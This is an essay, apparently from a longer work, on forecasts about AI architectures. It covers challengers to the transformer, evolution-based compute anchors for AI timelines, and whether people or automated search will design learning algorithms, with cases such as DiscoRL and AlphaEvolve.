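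In 2026, challengers to the transformer wanted better memory as well as lower computing costs. *Transformer奠基人Noam Shazeer离开Google加入OpenAI，担任架构研究负责人* (2026), an article from the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网, draws on work from Google DeepMind to summarise the complaint that transformers are poor at maintaining a changing internal state and that, when they reason in writing, they look back over earlier text rather than update a memory. The article overstates the case by calling the need for a new architecture an industry consensus, since MiniMax had returned to full attention only months earlier and the hybrids still keep some of it.

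The start-up Pathway is among the companies trying to replace the transformer. Lorica (2026), in *What Comes After Transformers?*, interviewed its chief executive, Zuzanna Stamirowska, about models that learn from experience and reason in "latent space", working through a problem in internal numbers without writing out each step in words. In May, Pathway staged a debate in a boxing ring. Two of the transformer's inventors, Łukasz Kaiser and Llion Jones, took part along with Mathias Lechner, a co-founder of the start-up Liquid AI, and Pathway's own Adrian Kosowski. The Neuron's *What the Transformer vs. Post-Transformer debate revealed about AI's next architecture* (2026) found no clear winner and put more weight on the tests that would decide between designs. The usual benchmarks are an obstacle for the challengers because they mostly measure what transformers already do well, so a model's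 ability to learn continually might add little to its score.

Another new company, Accelerated Understanding, models physical data instead of language. According to 凤凰网科技's *拒绝贝索斯重金邀约后，他们做出一款绕开Transformer的新AI* (2026), a Chinese report based on Reuters, its founders Anima Anandkumar and Benedikt Jenik use neural operators. These networks learn to turn one continuous pattern into another, such as today's temperatures across a region into tomorrow's. The company says its model can take in 5 trillion units of data at once, about 5 million times as much as the leading models from Anthropic and Google. The units describe physical quantities, not words, so the comparison shows little about language. Even if neural operators came to dominate weather forecasting and chip design, Frankle would still win, because the bet covers only natural language processing.

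Some of the people who built today's leading models have also turned to architecture. Jerry Tworek was one of the strongest believers in reinforcement learning at OpenAI. *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026), from the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心, reports that he no longer thinks reinforcement learning has led to human-level general intelligence, and that he and a former leader of Google's model work are now pursuing the next architecture. Their move is evidence that well-informed people see room for improvement, though founders of new companies also have a strong incentive to say so.

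The most prominent move was by Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the 2017 transformer paper and co-led Google's Gemini models. In June 2026 he announced that he was leaving for OpenAI, less than two years after Google paid more than $2 billion to hire him back along with part of his start-up's team, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026). OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said Shazeer would lead its architecture research.

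Shazeer's appointment at OpenAI doesn't necessarily mean that the transformer's inventors have given up on it. 龙玥 reports in *谷歌天才研究员Shazeer跳槽OpenAI，被誉为“Transformer之父”* that he has two tasks there, to explore new architectures and to keep developing the transformer. A company that expected to replace the transformer soon would have less reason to assign him the second task. His move is also nearly irrelevant to the bet because it came little more than six months before the deadline, and large models take years to plan, as Rush pointed out in 2022.

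## What it would cost to repeat evolution

Frankle and Rush both argued from the history of AI research. Other forecasters start from evolution, and treat the computation it took to produce intelligence as an upper bound on what engineers would need.

### If blind evolution could do it

The roboticist Hans Moravec made this argument as early as 1976. He thought animal brains showed that intelligence was possible, just as birds, bats and insects had shown that flight was possible long before people built aeroplanes. The philosopher David Chalmers later argued more briefly that evolution produced human intelligence by a mechanical process, so people can probably produce it too, before long.

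In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) distinguish two claims within this argument. The first is that if a blind search found a design for intelligence, such designs can't be extremely rare, so engineers should be able to find one by some method. The second is that a particular method, the genetic algorithm, should be able to repeat what evolution did if the computer is fast enough. A genetic algorithm produces many variants of a program, scores them, and makes the next generation from altered copies of the best.

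Shulman and Bostrom estimated how fast a computer would have to be to replay evolution. About 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time. If each has 100,000 neurons, as a fruit fly does, insects have 10²⁴ neurons in total, and multiplying by ten accounts for all other animals. Simulating one neuron takes about one operation per second in models that treat groups of neurons as a unit, and up to 10 billion in the most detailed models. To replay a billion years in one year, the simulation must also run a billion times faster than real time.

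They estimated that repeating evolution would take 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations a second for a year. The low end looks like a mistake, since simulating 10²⁵ neurons at one operation a second each, a billion times faster than real time, would take 10³⁴. Either figure was far beyond the fastest supercomputer of the time, which managed 10¹⁶. A century of progress at the pace they assumed would have raised that only to about 10³¹.

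Engineers would not have to copy evolution's inefficiencies. Much of natural selection acts on traits unrelated to intelligence, such as immune systems. Mutations that have always been fatal keep recurring, and selection often works against larger brains because they use so much energy. But Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether avoiding these inefficiencies would reduce the computation needed by five orders of magnitude (factors of ten) or 25, and the case for genetic algorithms depends almost entirely on that number.

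### Every observer finds that intelligence evolved

Both claims also assume that evolution did not need extraordinary luck to produce intelligence. An observation selection effect keeps us from telling whether this is true, because people will find that intelligence evolved on their own planet whether that happens on most planets with life or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. If the odds are very low, a computer that repeated Earth's history once would almost certainly produce nothing intelligent.

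Whether our existence is evidence about those odds depends on a disputed rule of reasoning. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the dispute with a fair coin toss. Heads creates ten people and tails creates a thousand, each in a numbered room, and you find that yours is numbered ten or lower.

- **The self-sampling assumption** tells you to reason as if you were a random member of the set of observers who actually exist. Heads guarantees a low number, while tails gives you only a 1% chance of one, so the probability of heads is 100/101.
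- **The self-indication assumption** adds that your existence favours hypotheses with more observers. Before you look at the number, tails is 100 times as likely as heads. The low number then cancels this advantage exactly, and the two become equally likely.

Under self-indication, easy evolution starts out about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely as hard evolution, because it would produce that many times as many observers like us. No realistic amount of biological evidence could reverse that. The rule also has the strange result that anyone who gives even a tiny probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like themselves must become certain that they live in one. It seems unwise to base an engineering forecast on a principle that settles a biological question almost regardless of the evidence.

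Under the self-sampling assumption, the fact that humans evolved is not evidence about how likely evolution is to produce intelligence, because all observers would find that they had evolved whether that likelihood was high or low. The evidence has to come from features of the evolutionary record that observers would not necessarily find.

### Octopuses, crows and the age of the Earth

Convergent evolution, the independent appearance of a similar trait in separate lineages, is one such feature. Any observers must find that intelligence evolved among their own ancestors, but nothing guarantees that it also began to evolve in other lineages. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm-like animal with a very primitive nervous system that lived at least 560 million years ago, but octopuses also evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the ability to use tools. Crows,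 whose line separated from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools, and elephants rival the great apes on several tests. Evolving a fairly clever animal from one with a simple nervous system therefore doesn't seem to require extraordinary luck.

This covers only the middle part of the evolution of human intelligence. The worm-like ancestor already had neurons, which may have been very hard to evolve, and it may have carried some obscure gene that made later intelligence possible. No other species has reached the human level, though humans might have prevented that by filling the niche first. Shulman and Bostrom also warn that the design of an octopus's brain may not extend to human abilities, much as a chess program can't be extended to do other jobs.

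The timing of evolution gives a separate check. The economist Robin Hanson imagines people who each have one hour to open five locks by trial and error. The average time needed to open a lock ranges from a hundredth of an hour to 100 hours, depending on the lock, and we hear only from people who open all five. For them, the hard locks all took about the same time, because anyone who spent long on one ran out of time. This would be true even of a lock that takes a million years on average. The time left at the end also tends to match the time spent on each hard lock.

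Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and may stay habitable for another 1.1 billion. Call a step in evolution hard if its average waiting time is longer than the planet's whole habitable life. The chance of completing n such steps within a given time rises with the nth power of that time, so among planets where intelligence evolves, the share that get there as early as Earth did is

(4.5 ÷ 5.6)ⁿ

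This probability is about a fifth with seven hard steps, about 1% with 20, and practically zero with 100. Evolution may have needed a few extremely improbable events, but probably not hundreds. Under the same model, it is very unlikely that more than one hard step occurred in the 6 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

The physicist Brandon Carter drew a more pessimistic conclusion from the same dates. The typical time needed to evolve intelligence has no obvious connection to the lifetime of a star. If it were much shorter, we would expect to have appeared early in Earth's history. Since we appeared late, it is probably much longer than a star's lifetime, and most planets like ours probably never produce intelligent life.

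The two conclusions are compatible, but it matters to an engineer which steps required luck. If the hard steps were the origin of life or of complex cells, engineers don't have to repeat them. If one was the first neuron, engineers might already have copied the important part, or might have missed something subtle about it. Under the self-sampling assumption, the evidence therefore moderately supports the argument from evolution, mainly for the period after nervous systems appeared.

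### Deriving the evolution anchor

In July 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, used evolution as one of six estimates of the computation needed for transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that could multiply the world's rate of economic growth several times over. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, tied each estimate to a quantity from biology:

| Anchor | What the training is assumed to involve | Median operations |
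| --- | --- | --- |
| Lifetime | Learning about as efficiently as a person does from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network whose attempts take around half a minute each to judge | 10³¹ |
| Genome | A model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same kind of network, with attempts of around nine hours | 3 × 10³⁴ |
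| Neural network, long horizon | The same kind of network, with attempts of around a year | 10³⁸ |
| Evolution | All the computation in animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ |

The lifetime and evolution anchors rest on different assumptions about what makes brains intelligent. According to *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, the lifetime anchor assumes that intelligence comes mostly from a brain's way of learning, while the evolution anchor assumes that it comes mostly from the process of finding the brain's initial structure and way of learning.

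The evolution figure takes two multiplications. Cotra assumed that the average ancestor was about as simple as a nematode, a tiny worm, and that about 10²¹ such animals were alive at a time. One well-studied nematode has some 7,500 connections between its neurons, so she allowed each worm 10,000 operations a second:

10²¹ animals × 10⁴ operations a second = 10²⁵ operations a second

Neurons appeared roughly 600 million years ago, or about 10¹⁶ seconds:

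10²⁵ operations a second × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁴¹ operations

There is a case for counting nematodes. Today's roughly 7 billion people, at 10¹⁵ operations a second each, perform about 7 × 10²⁴ operations a second in total. That is close to the nematodes' total, but for most of the past there were no people. The inputs are very uncertain, however. The nematode population alone could be ten times larger or smaller.

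Cotra's figure is a total number of operations, whereas Shulman and Bostrom gave a speed for a run lasting a year. A year has about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, so their range corresponds to a total of between 3 × 10³⁸ and 3 × 10⁵¹ operations. Cotra's figure is toward the lower end of that range.

Cotra thought evolution's total computation was probably more than engineers would need. AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, took about 10²³ operations to train, which is less than a second's worth of evolution by this count. If its training had been only as efficient as evolution, it should have been no more capable than the first jellyfish-like animals. Natural populations are also much larger than an efficient search would require, and survival is a noisy test of ability. Cotra put the chance that 2020's methods would need more computation than evolution's total at about 10%, and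 considered 25% defensible.

### The cost of a world to evolve in

Cotra's calculation includes only the computation inside nervous systems, but a computer would also have to simulate the environment in which animals evolved. Simulating a Go board takes almost no computation, whereas simulating a planet with weather, plants and predators could take far more than simulating the brains of its animals.

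If simulating the world takes as many operations as simulating all the nervous systems in it, 10²⁵ a second, then each ten-metre square of the Earth's surface (about 5 × 10¹⁴ square metres in total) gets about 2 × 10¹² a second, roughly what an ordinary graphics card can do. That might be enough for the scenery of a good video game, but it leaves only 10,000 operations a second for each nematode's surroundings. Allowing each worm a billion a second would raise the total for the whole simulation to about 10⁴⁶ operations.

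Shulman and Bostrom doubted that the best environment for evolving intelligence would closely resemble nature. An artificial environment could reward reasoning directly and leave out most of the physics. They also considered letting simulated animals control robots in the real world. This would remove the need to simulate an environment, but evolution would then run at its natural speed and might take millions of years. Nobody has shown how simple an environment can be and still produce general intelligence, so the computing power needed to simulate one could be negligible or prohibitively large.

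In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt tried to estimate the computation needed to simulate the environment, a problem raised by the forecaster Nuño Sempere, but found it too hard to make progress on. They instead started from the sunlight that reaches the Earth and converted energy into operations, which gave upper limits of 6 × 10⁴⁰ at the efficiency of a human brain and 2 × 10⁴⁰ at that of a whole human body. Both are slightly below Cotra's figure. But at the brain's efficiency, all the sunlight since the first neurons would allow around 10⁴⁷ operations, so their much lower limits presumably depend on their assuming that only a small fraction of it passed through living things. The limits also cover only the computation done by organisms and leave out the computation needed to simulate the rocks and weather around them.

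### Where the 2020 forecast went wrong

Cotra combined the six anchors with forecasts of spending, chip prices and better methods to estimate that transformative AI would arrive in the early 2050s. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) looks back at why that date now seems too late. It misstates the evolution anchor as 10⁴⁵ operations, ten thousand times the figure in Cotra's report, but this doesn't affect its main finding, which is about growth rates.

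Effective compute is the amount of computing power multiplied by how efficiently the best methods use it. Alexander compares the growth that Cotra expected, along with Tom Davidson in a 2023 update of the model, with measurements from 2020 to 2025:

| Growth per year | Expected | Measured |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computing power used in training | about 2.8× | 3.6× |
| Efficiency of methods | 1.3× | 3.0× |
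| Effective compute | 3.6× | 10.7× |

(The 2.8 comes from dividing 3.6 by 1.3.) Measured in logarithms, methods account for about three quarters of the gap.

The date depends more on the growth rate than on the anchor. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations to train, which is 18 orders of magnitude below the evolution anchor. Effective compute would grow by that much in 32 years at the expected rate and in 17 or 18 at the measured rate, though neither rate is likely to last that long. Raising the anchor ten-thousandfold, as the misprint does, would add only about four years at the measured rate.

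Cotra based her estimate of how fast methods improve mainly on one paper, which measured how much computation it took to match AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest. That amount fell 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, partly because researchers could not yet measure their progress on it directly. She said she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

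Even the unadjusted 1.7 would have been well below 3.0. Alexander explains that matching AlexNet had become easy, with little left to gain, while methods at the frontier still had a lot of room to improve. This fits the finding by Gundlach and colleagues that the transformer's advantage over older networks grows with compute. The forecast was designed to work without knowing which methods would win, and it therefore failed mostly because it misjudged how fast methods would improve.

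With the measured rates, Davidson's version of the model gives a date of 2030 for artificial general intelligence, which Alexander notes matches current expectations. This agreement is a weak test of the model, because the people who hold those expectations have seen the same recent progress.

### Moravec's forecast and Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), which stages a dialogue with an imaginary version of Moravec. The real Moravec, in his 1988 book *Mind Children*, used the retina, the best-understood part of the visual system, to estimate that a brain performs about 10¹³ operations a second. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed by 2010. They did in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow.

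Yudkowsky argues that the date depends on three things: how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind requires given that knowledge. Forecasters can plot only the first. Biology gives one value for the third, but that value applies to evolution's methods, which are very unlike an engineer's. He was confident that good engineers could match a brain with fewer operations than a brain uses. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, so a brain needs huge numbers of them working at once, while a chip can do billions of steps in sequence.

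Several commenters on the essay said it misrepresents Moravec. The AI researcher Paul Christiano quoted the book's prediction that a computer of human-like power would be available for $10 million before 2010 and for $1,000 by 2030. He read this as a forecast that AI would begin to have major effects somewhere between those dates. The writer gwern added that Moravec, at least in his later work, expected serious research to begin only once hardware was cheap, with results to follow later. On that reading, the forecast has been fairly accurate so far.

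Carl Shulman, Bostrom's co-author in 2012, defended the focus on hardware as the more promising thing to measure, because computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude and the number of researchers by only a few. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI researcher, objected that no realistic amount of hardware would let a 1960s chatbot compete with GPT-3. Christiano's figures from computer chess suggest why both positions seem plausible. Modern software could have won the 1995 computer championship with about a fiftieth of the computation that the winner used, while modern hardware would have cut the cost more than a thousandfold. Hardware matters far more by this measure, but software looks more important if the target is the 2015 standard of play, because the old programs could not reach it at any practical scale.

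Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of the criticism concerns assumptions Cotra's report explicitly does not make about how people will develop transformative AI. This is fair for the evolution anchor, because it requires no particular design, but less convincing for the three neural-network anchors, which extrapolate from the behaviour of 2020's networks to much larger ones.

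Yudkowsky also expected people to find a new approach before the existing one succeeded in the 2050s. Alexander judges that this had not happened by early 2026, although Yudkowsky was right to expect shorter timelines. That judgment depends on whether "approach" means the architecture or the training method. The transformer was still the standard architecture, but training methods had changed considerably with the spread of reinforcement learning for reasoning.

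### What a ceiling leaves open

An upper bound on the computation needed can be useful even if it is far too high. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky accepts most of the specific weaknesses that critics have found but still values the method for the limits it sets. If evolution needed no more than 10⁴¹ operations and no great luck, anyone who thinks machines can never reach human intelligence has to explain why the same search would fail on a computer.

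The upper bound based on repeating evolution does not favour any method, including evolutionary search. Testing a variant in a genetic algorithm yields little more than a score, while gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, also shows which way to adjust each of perhaps billions of weights. Engineers therefore have an obvious reason to choose gradient descent where both methods can do the job. They may still use automated search for narrower tasks, such as designing a learning algorithm, with a tiny fraction of the computation needed to repeat evolution.

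A modern training run uses about 10²⁵ operations, and by Cotra's estimate, repeating evolution would take about 10¹⁶ times as many. A company could afford the compute for every other anchor in the table long before it could afford that much, and it would try those first. If any of them worked, nobody would have much reason to repeat evolution, even if Cotra's estimate were accurate.

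## Will people or automated search design the learning algorithm?

Repeating evolution in full would take far too much computation, but forecasters also use evolution as a model of how people will build a general intelligence. On this view, engineers write a fairly simple training program, and training produces a mind that they did not design, much as natural selection produced the human brain. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2021 that people would design the important part, the learning algorithm. In 2019, the computer scientist Jeff Clune forecast that automated search would probably produce general intelligence first. Each was right about some things. AI systems that write code have since taken on much of the work, though such systems played little part in either forecast.

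### One algorithm that produces another

Training a program to play Pac-Man involves two algorithms. The outer one is the training process, which adjusts the model's weights. The inner one is the trained model, which takes in the pixels and chooses the moves. Evolution has a similar structure, with natural selection as the outer algorithm and the brain as the inner one.

Evolution produced a brain that can learn things nobody is born knowing, such as algebra. If training could similarly produce an inner algorithm that learns, that algorithm might learn better than any that developers know how to write.

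In *AI-GAs*, Clune (2019) proposed building an AI-generating algorithm (AI-GA), which starts from something simple and produces general AI by itself. He contrasted this with the "manual" approach, in which researchers discover the building blocks of intelligence one at a time and then fit them together. His list of possible blocks has almost 60 entries, including attention, planning and curiosity, and he considered it far from complete. He thought combining them all might take an effort like the Apollo programme.

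An AI-GA would automate three things: the architecture, the learning algorithm, and the environments in which the system learns. Clune expected the environments to be the hardest. A program that plays Go against itself always has an opponent of the right strength, but playing Go won't teach it to drive or write poetry. Rewarding intelligence directly doesn't work either. If someone bred bacteria for their scores on IQ tests, every bacterium would fail, so the scores wouldn't show which ones to breed. The search therefore has to keep inventing tasks that are just hard enough for the current learner.

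Clune's main evidence, like some of Sutton's, was that learned features had replaced hand-designed ones in computer vision. He expected the same to happen to the design of networks and learning algorithms. By 2019 a search program had produced the architecture with the best result on ImageNet. Evolution also showed that a search process could produce a learning algorithm.

Jeff Clune thought an AI-generating algorithm (AI-GA) was more likely than the manual approach to produce general AI first, though he was very uncertain and gave no date. He also expected manually designed systems to be more useful in the near to middle term, so their success so far does not contradict his forecast.

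However, the manual approach has proved easier than he feared. The transformer combines fairly few human-designed parts, several of them on his list, such as attention, normalisation and skip connections (which carry a signal past a layer unchanged). Planning and understanding what other people believe are also on the list, but language models acquired some ability at both through training, without developers having to build separate modules for them.

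### Source code as the genome

Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, expected automated search to play some part in building artificial general intelligence (AGI). He therefore defined exactly what he was rejecting. In his definition, the evolution analogy holds only if all of the following are true:

- People write an outer algorithm that searches automatically for an inner algorithm.
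- The outer algorithm does most of the real design work, so people who examine the result can't tell how it works or why it learns.
- The inner algorithm is the AGI by itself. It can work through a hard new question without further help from the outer algorithm, just as a person can answer without first having several generations of descendants.

Automated search does not count as designing the learning algorithm if it only adjusts settings in a human-written program, such as the number of layers, because people did most of the design. A system that must keep updating its weights while it thinks does not count either, because the outer algorithm that updates them is still running. Byrnes considered this second kind of system very plausible.

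He preferred to compare the genome to source code. The two analogies match the parts of biology to different parts of AI development:

| In biology | Evolution analogy | Byrnes's analogy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evolution | Training | Engineers |
| The inborn ability to learn | Something that training creates inside the model | Code that the engineers wrote |
| Learning during a lifetime | What the model learns while people use it | Training |

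In a companion essay, which Rohin Shah (then at DeepMind) summarised in the Alignment Newsletter, Byrnes expected people to build an AGI from a model of the world, an estimate of future reward and a planner. All three would keep learning after release, using the same algorithm that had trained them.

The disagreement matters for safety because people can inspect a learning algorithm they wrote much more easily than one that training created. Byrnes expected hard problems in both scenarios and did not say that his was safer.

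### Why engineers might keep the job

Byrnes first looked at how engineers have copied nature. The Wright brothers studied soaring birds and borrowed ideas from them, but did not breed flying machines over many generations. Engineers have taken the same approach to walking robots and to artificial photosynthesis, which turns sunlight into fuel. In each case, they try to understand the principle, build something, test it and revise it.

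A commenter replied that machine learning differs from all of these fields because it already relies on enormous automated searches, such as training a network. Byrnes largely accepted the point, saying that "outside views only go so far".

Byrnes's other historical argument was that people had invented every well-known learning algorithm, including convolutional networks and temporal-difference learning, which improves an estimate of future reward by comparing it with the estimate made a moment later. He thought this was because automated search works best for programs that need little computation to run and are too complicated to write by hand. An image classifier meets both conditions, since it can run thousands of times a second and has to capture the shape and colour of everything from trucks to fish. A learning algorithm meets neither, since it may run for weeks on a supercomputer and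 depends on a few simple principles.

A rough calculation shows how little a slow search can find out. Suppose a lab tests 1,000 candidate learning algorithms at a time, each test takes a month, and the lab keeps only the best. Choosing one candidate out of 1,000 provides about 10 bits of information, because 2¹⁰ is roughly 1,000. After ten years, the lab has gained

120 rounds × 10 bits = 1,200 bits

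or 150 bytes. That is enough to specify a short formula or a good set of settings. It is tiny compared with the human genome, which holds somewhat less than a gigabyte, although much of the genome has nothing to do with learning.

The compute needed for all those tests is another reason to let people design the learning algorithm. Quintin Pope, in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, points out that the best way known to turn a fixed amount of compute into ability is to train one big model rather than millions of tiny ones with slightly different designs. Developers can tune the training process on small models first, but most of the compute then goes into the large run.

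A commenter objected that Byrnes had ignored Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson", which seems to favour search over human design. Byrnes answered that Sutton was warning against writing facts about the world into a program, such as the value of a queen in chess, and not against writing learning algorithms. He added that people wrote the learning algorithms in Sutton's examples, and that people also invented the transformer, which hardly anyone regards as a step in the wrong direction. Byrnes's reading of the examples is fair, though Clune drew the opposite conclusion from the same essay.

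### The cost of running a black box

Byrnes also argued that an algorithm found by blind search would run slowly. Two transformers of the same design, one trained on English and the other on images, run almost the same sequence of operations on a chip, but with different numbers. Two ordinary programs, by contrast, such as one that sorts a list and one that analyses sound waves, use the chip in completely different ways because programmers and their tools fitted each program to the hardware.

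If a network needs to sort a list and nobody planned for that, training may find a way to sort by multiplying matrices, but this will probably be far slower than ordinary sorting code. Byrnes expected an AGI to need several kinds of calculation, so a single fixed design would suit some of them badly. He guessed that the slowdown could reach several factors of ten.

One commenter expected it to be well below a factor of ten, because developers can choose an architecture that suits the hardware and let training learn to use it well. Byrnes replied with the example of a plain LSTM that has to invent tree search, the method chess programs use to explore moves and replies, but has no natural way to store and revisit branches. Neither had measurements.

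Tools have since made the problem smaller. To sort a long list, a language model can write a few lines of code and run them at the speed of ordinary software. Reasoning models still explore alternatives by writing them out one token at a time, which is an inefficient way to search.

### Learning while the weights stay fixed

Several commenters thought GPT-3 had already undermined the argument. Given a few examples of an unfamiliar task, GPT-3 can often complete another correctly without any change to its weights, which is called in-context learning. Its activations, the temporary numbers that its layers compute from the input, hold what it has learned from the examples.

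Byrnes had described a learning algorithm as something that could read a book and then understand the subject better. A commenter pointed out that GPT-3 could already do this with a 1,000-word article. Nobody wrote a procedure for this ability, which GPT-3 gained when its developers trained it to predict text. The commenter suspected that Byrnes was counting only algorithms that people understand. If so, it was no surprise that people had designed them all.

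Clune's paper also described a forerunner of in-context learning, in which an outer algorithm trained recurrent networks on many related tasks. Given a new task, such a network learned how to explore and when to exploit what it had found, using only its activations. The tasks were simple and chosen to encourage learning, whereas GPT-3 acquired a broader version of this ability from ordinary text.

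Byrnes agreed this was impressive but doubted it could go far enough. He compared it to a person making sense of a hat shaped like a banana by combining two familiar ideas. Learning linear algebra is different, because each new concept depends on many others that the student has only just learned. He thought this required lasting changes to the connections in the brain, which would be equivalent to changing a language model's weights.

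He also saw a problem with training, which rewards knowledge more than the ability to learn. A model that already knows a biology textbook can answer the quiz without learning anything. Such a system would also need two separate ways to build up knowledge, one that changes weights and another that changes activations. Building only one and keeping it running seemed easier to him.

For Shah, the crux was whether people could build a reasonably efficient AGI that does not edit its own weights after training. He thought they could, since the system might write what it learned to an external memory and consult it later, and developers could retrain it from time to time. Byrnes replied that notes are not organised like real knowledge and become harder to use as they accumulate. Someone who repairs bicycles for a living has learned thousands of connected facts, and the right one comes to mind when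 a chain feels loose.

Later evidence mostly favours Shah. In 2024 Google gave Gemini 1.5 Pro a grammar book, a word list and about 400 example sentences for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers. With its weights fixed, the model translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material. This is close to the test Byrnes had proposed, since the model read a book and could then do something new. Coding agents now keep notes in files and consult them during long tasks, and developers release retrained models every few months, much as Shah expected. AI that constantly updates its weights while in use is still a research goal rather than the leading design.

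In-context learning therefore comes close to meeting all three of Byrnes's conditions. An outer algorithm found it, nobody designed its inner workings, and it runs without further training. Byrnes had said that the evolution analogy was most likely to work for this kind of system, and that his argument against this case was probably the weakest point in that part of the essay. But in-context learning depends on an architecture and a training procedure that people designed, and it hasn't replaced either.

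Another commenter took a more moderate view, suggesting that a fully automated approach might need 10³³ operations instead of 10²⁸, or 100,000 times more. The commenter cited weak progress in automating the design of learning algorithms and GPT-3's unexpected ability to learn. The higher figure is still far below Cotra's 10⁴¹ for repeating evolution.

### A learning rule found by machine

In-context learning appeared as a by-product of training. Researchers have also searched for learning algorithms deliberately, and a commenter accused Byrnes of overlooking this work. AutoML-Zero, a 2020 Google project, evolved small programs from basic mathematical operations and rediscovered simple neural networks trained by gradient descent. In 2021, a search for reinforcement learning algorithms by John Co-Reyes and colleagues arrived at temporal-difference learning.

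Byrnes answered that Co-Reyes's team had searched only for one formula, the loss function, which the rest of the program is built to minimize. He estimated that the formula contained at most 104 bits, while the program around it would take thousands of lines of human-written code. The set of possible formulas was large (up to 2¹⁰⁴, or about 2 × 10³¹), but the researchers had chosen it to include algorithms they already knew to be good. They could also read the winning formula and explain why it worked.

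*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) had already described a more radical attempt, in which a program discovered an entire update rule from data, including what the learner should predict. Byrnes allowed for such exceptions but found it telling that, as far as he knew, none had produced leading results. A year later, *Discovered Policy Optimisation* (2022) reported that searches that assumed little about the resulting algorithm had still not beaten hand-written reinforcement learning algorithms.

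The *Nature* paper *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025) describes a learning rule called DiscoRL. A reinforcement learning agent normally learns to predict quantities that people have chosen, such as the reward it can expect after each action. DiscoRL agents also make predictions that have no assigned meaning. A second neural network, the meta-network, takes in an agent's predictions and rewards and determines how the agent should change.

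The search works like this:

1. The meta-network starts with random weights, so its advice is useless at first.
2. A large population of agents plays different games, and all of them learn by following the same meta-network.
3. The program measures how well the agents do and calculates how each weight in the meta-network should change to make them learn better.
4. After many repetitions, the researchers freeze the meta-network and use it to train new agents on other games.

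This avoids the bottleneck in the earlier calculation because the games are quick to simulate and the search improves the meta-network by gradient descent instead of only selecting the best candidates.

The team discovered a first version of the rule, Disco57, on 57 Atari games. Researchers usually scale each game's score so that random play gets 0 and a human tester gets 1, then average the middle half of the results. According to a reader's summary, Disco57 scored 13.86 on this measure, higher than earlier human-designed rules *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026).

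That score somewhat overstates how well the rule works in general, because the search had used the same 57 games. Tests on other games are more informative. Oh and colleagues report that DiscoRL matched or beat the best existing methods on several benchmarks, and that it worked in games with very different images and controls from those used in the search. They also discovered a stronger version, Disco103, by adding two more collections of games and more experience to the search. Clune had hoped for this kind of scaling.

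DiscoRL is also closer than Co-Reyes's formula to the black box that Byrnes thought unlikely, because its rule is a neural network rather than a readable equation. The researchers could partly interpret the rule afterwards. They found that some of the extra predictions were forecasts of large rewards, or of how varied the agent's choices were about to become.

However, people still designed the agents, the meta-network and the method for improving it, and they chose the games. The project did not include Clune's third task, generating the environments automatically. It is also hard to say which search method is best. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, found a severe lack of comparisons between the available methods.

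Machine-discovered rules have had less success in training language models than in reinforcement learning. In 2023, a Google team found an optimizer called Lion by evolving short programs, but it did not displace AdamW, and people designed AdamW's rival, Muon. DiscoRL shows that automated search can produce a leading learning algorithm, but not that such algorithms will soon dominate.

### AI systems as the engineers

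Byrnes and Clune both contrasted human engineers with an automated search that doesn't understand what it is changing. Language models that write code are automated, but they can read earlier research, suggest why an experiment failed and write a new version of the program, which is how Byrnes said engineers work.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, combines a language model with evolutionary search. It keeps a collection of programs and improves them much as a genetic algorithm would, except that a Gemini model generates the changes to the code. These changes are more likely to make sense than random mutations, most of which are useless or harmful.

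AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best, based on a method from 1969, took 49. Google DeepMind also reported that AlphaEvolve, which itself uses Gemini models, made an important calculation in Gemini's training 23% faster, which cut the total training time by 1%.

AlphaEvolve produces ordinary code, which people can read and adapt to a particular chip, so Byrnes's argument about slow black boxes doesn't apply to it. It also accumulates discoveries in an external collection while the language model's weights stay fixed, as Shah thought an AI system could.

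AI systems now write most of the code at the leading laboratories, but writing code is only part of designing an algorithm. According to the news site Decrypt, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, but that a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, and it attributed its latest model's unusually high score to more compute and organisational investment.

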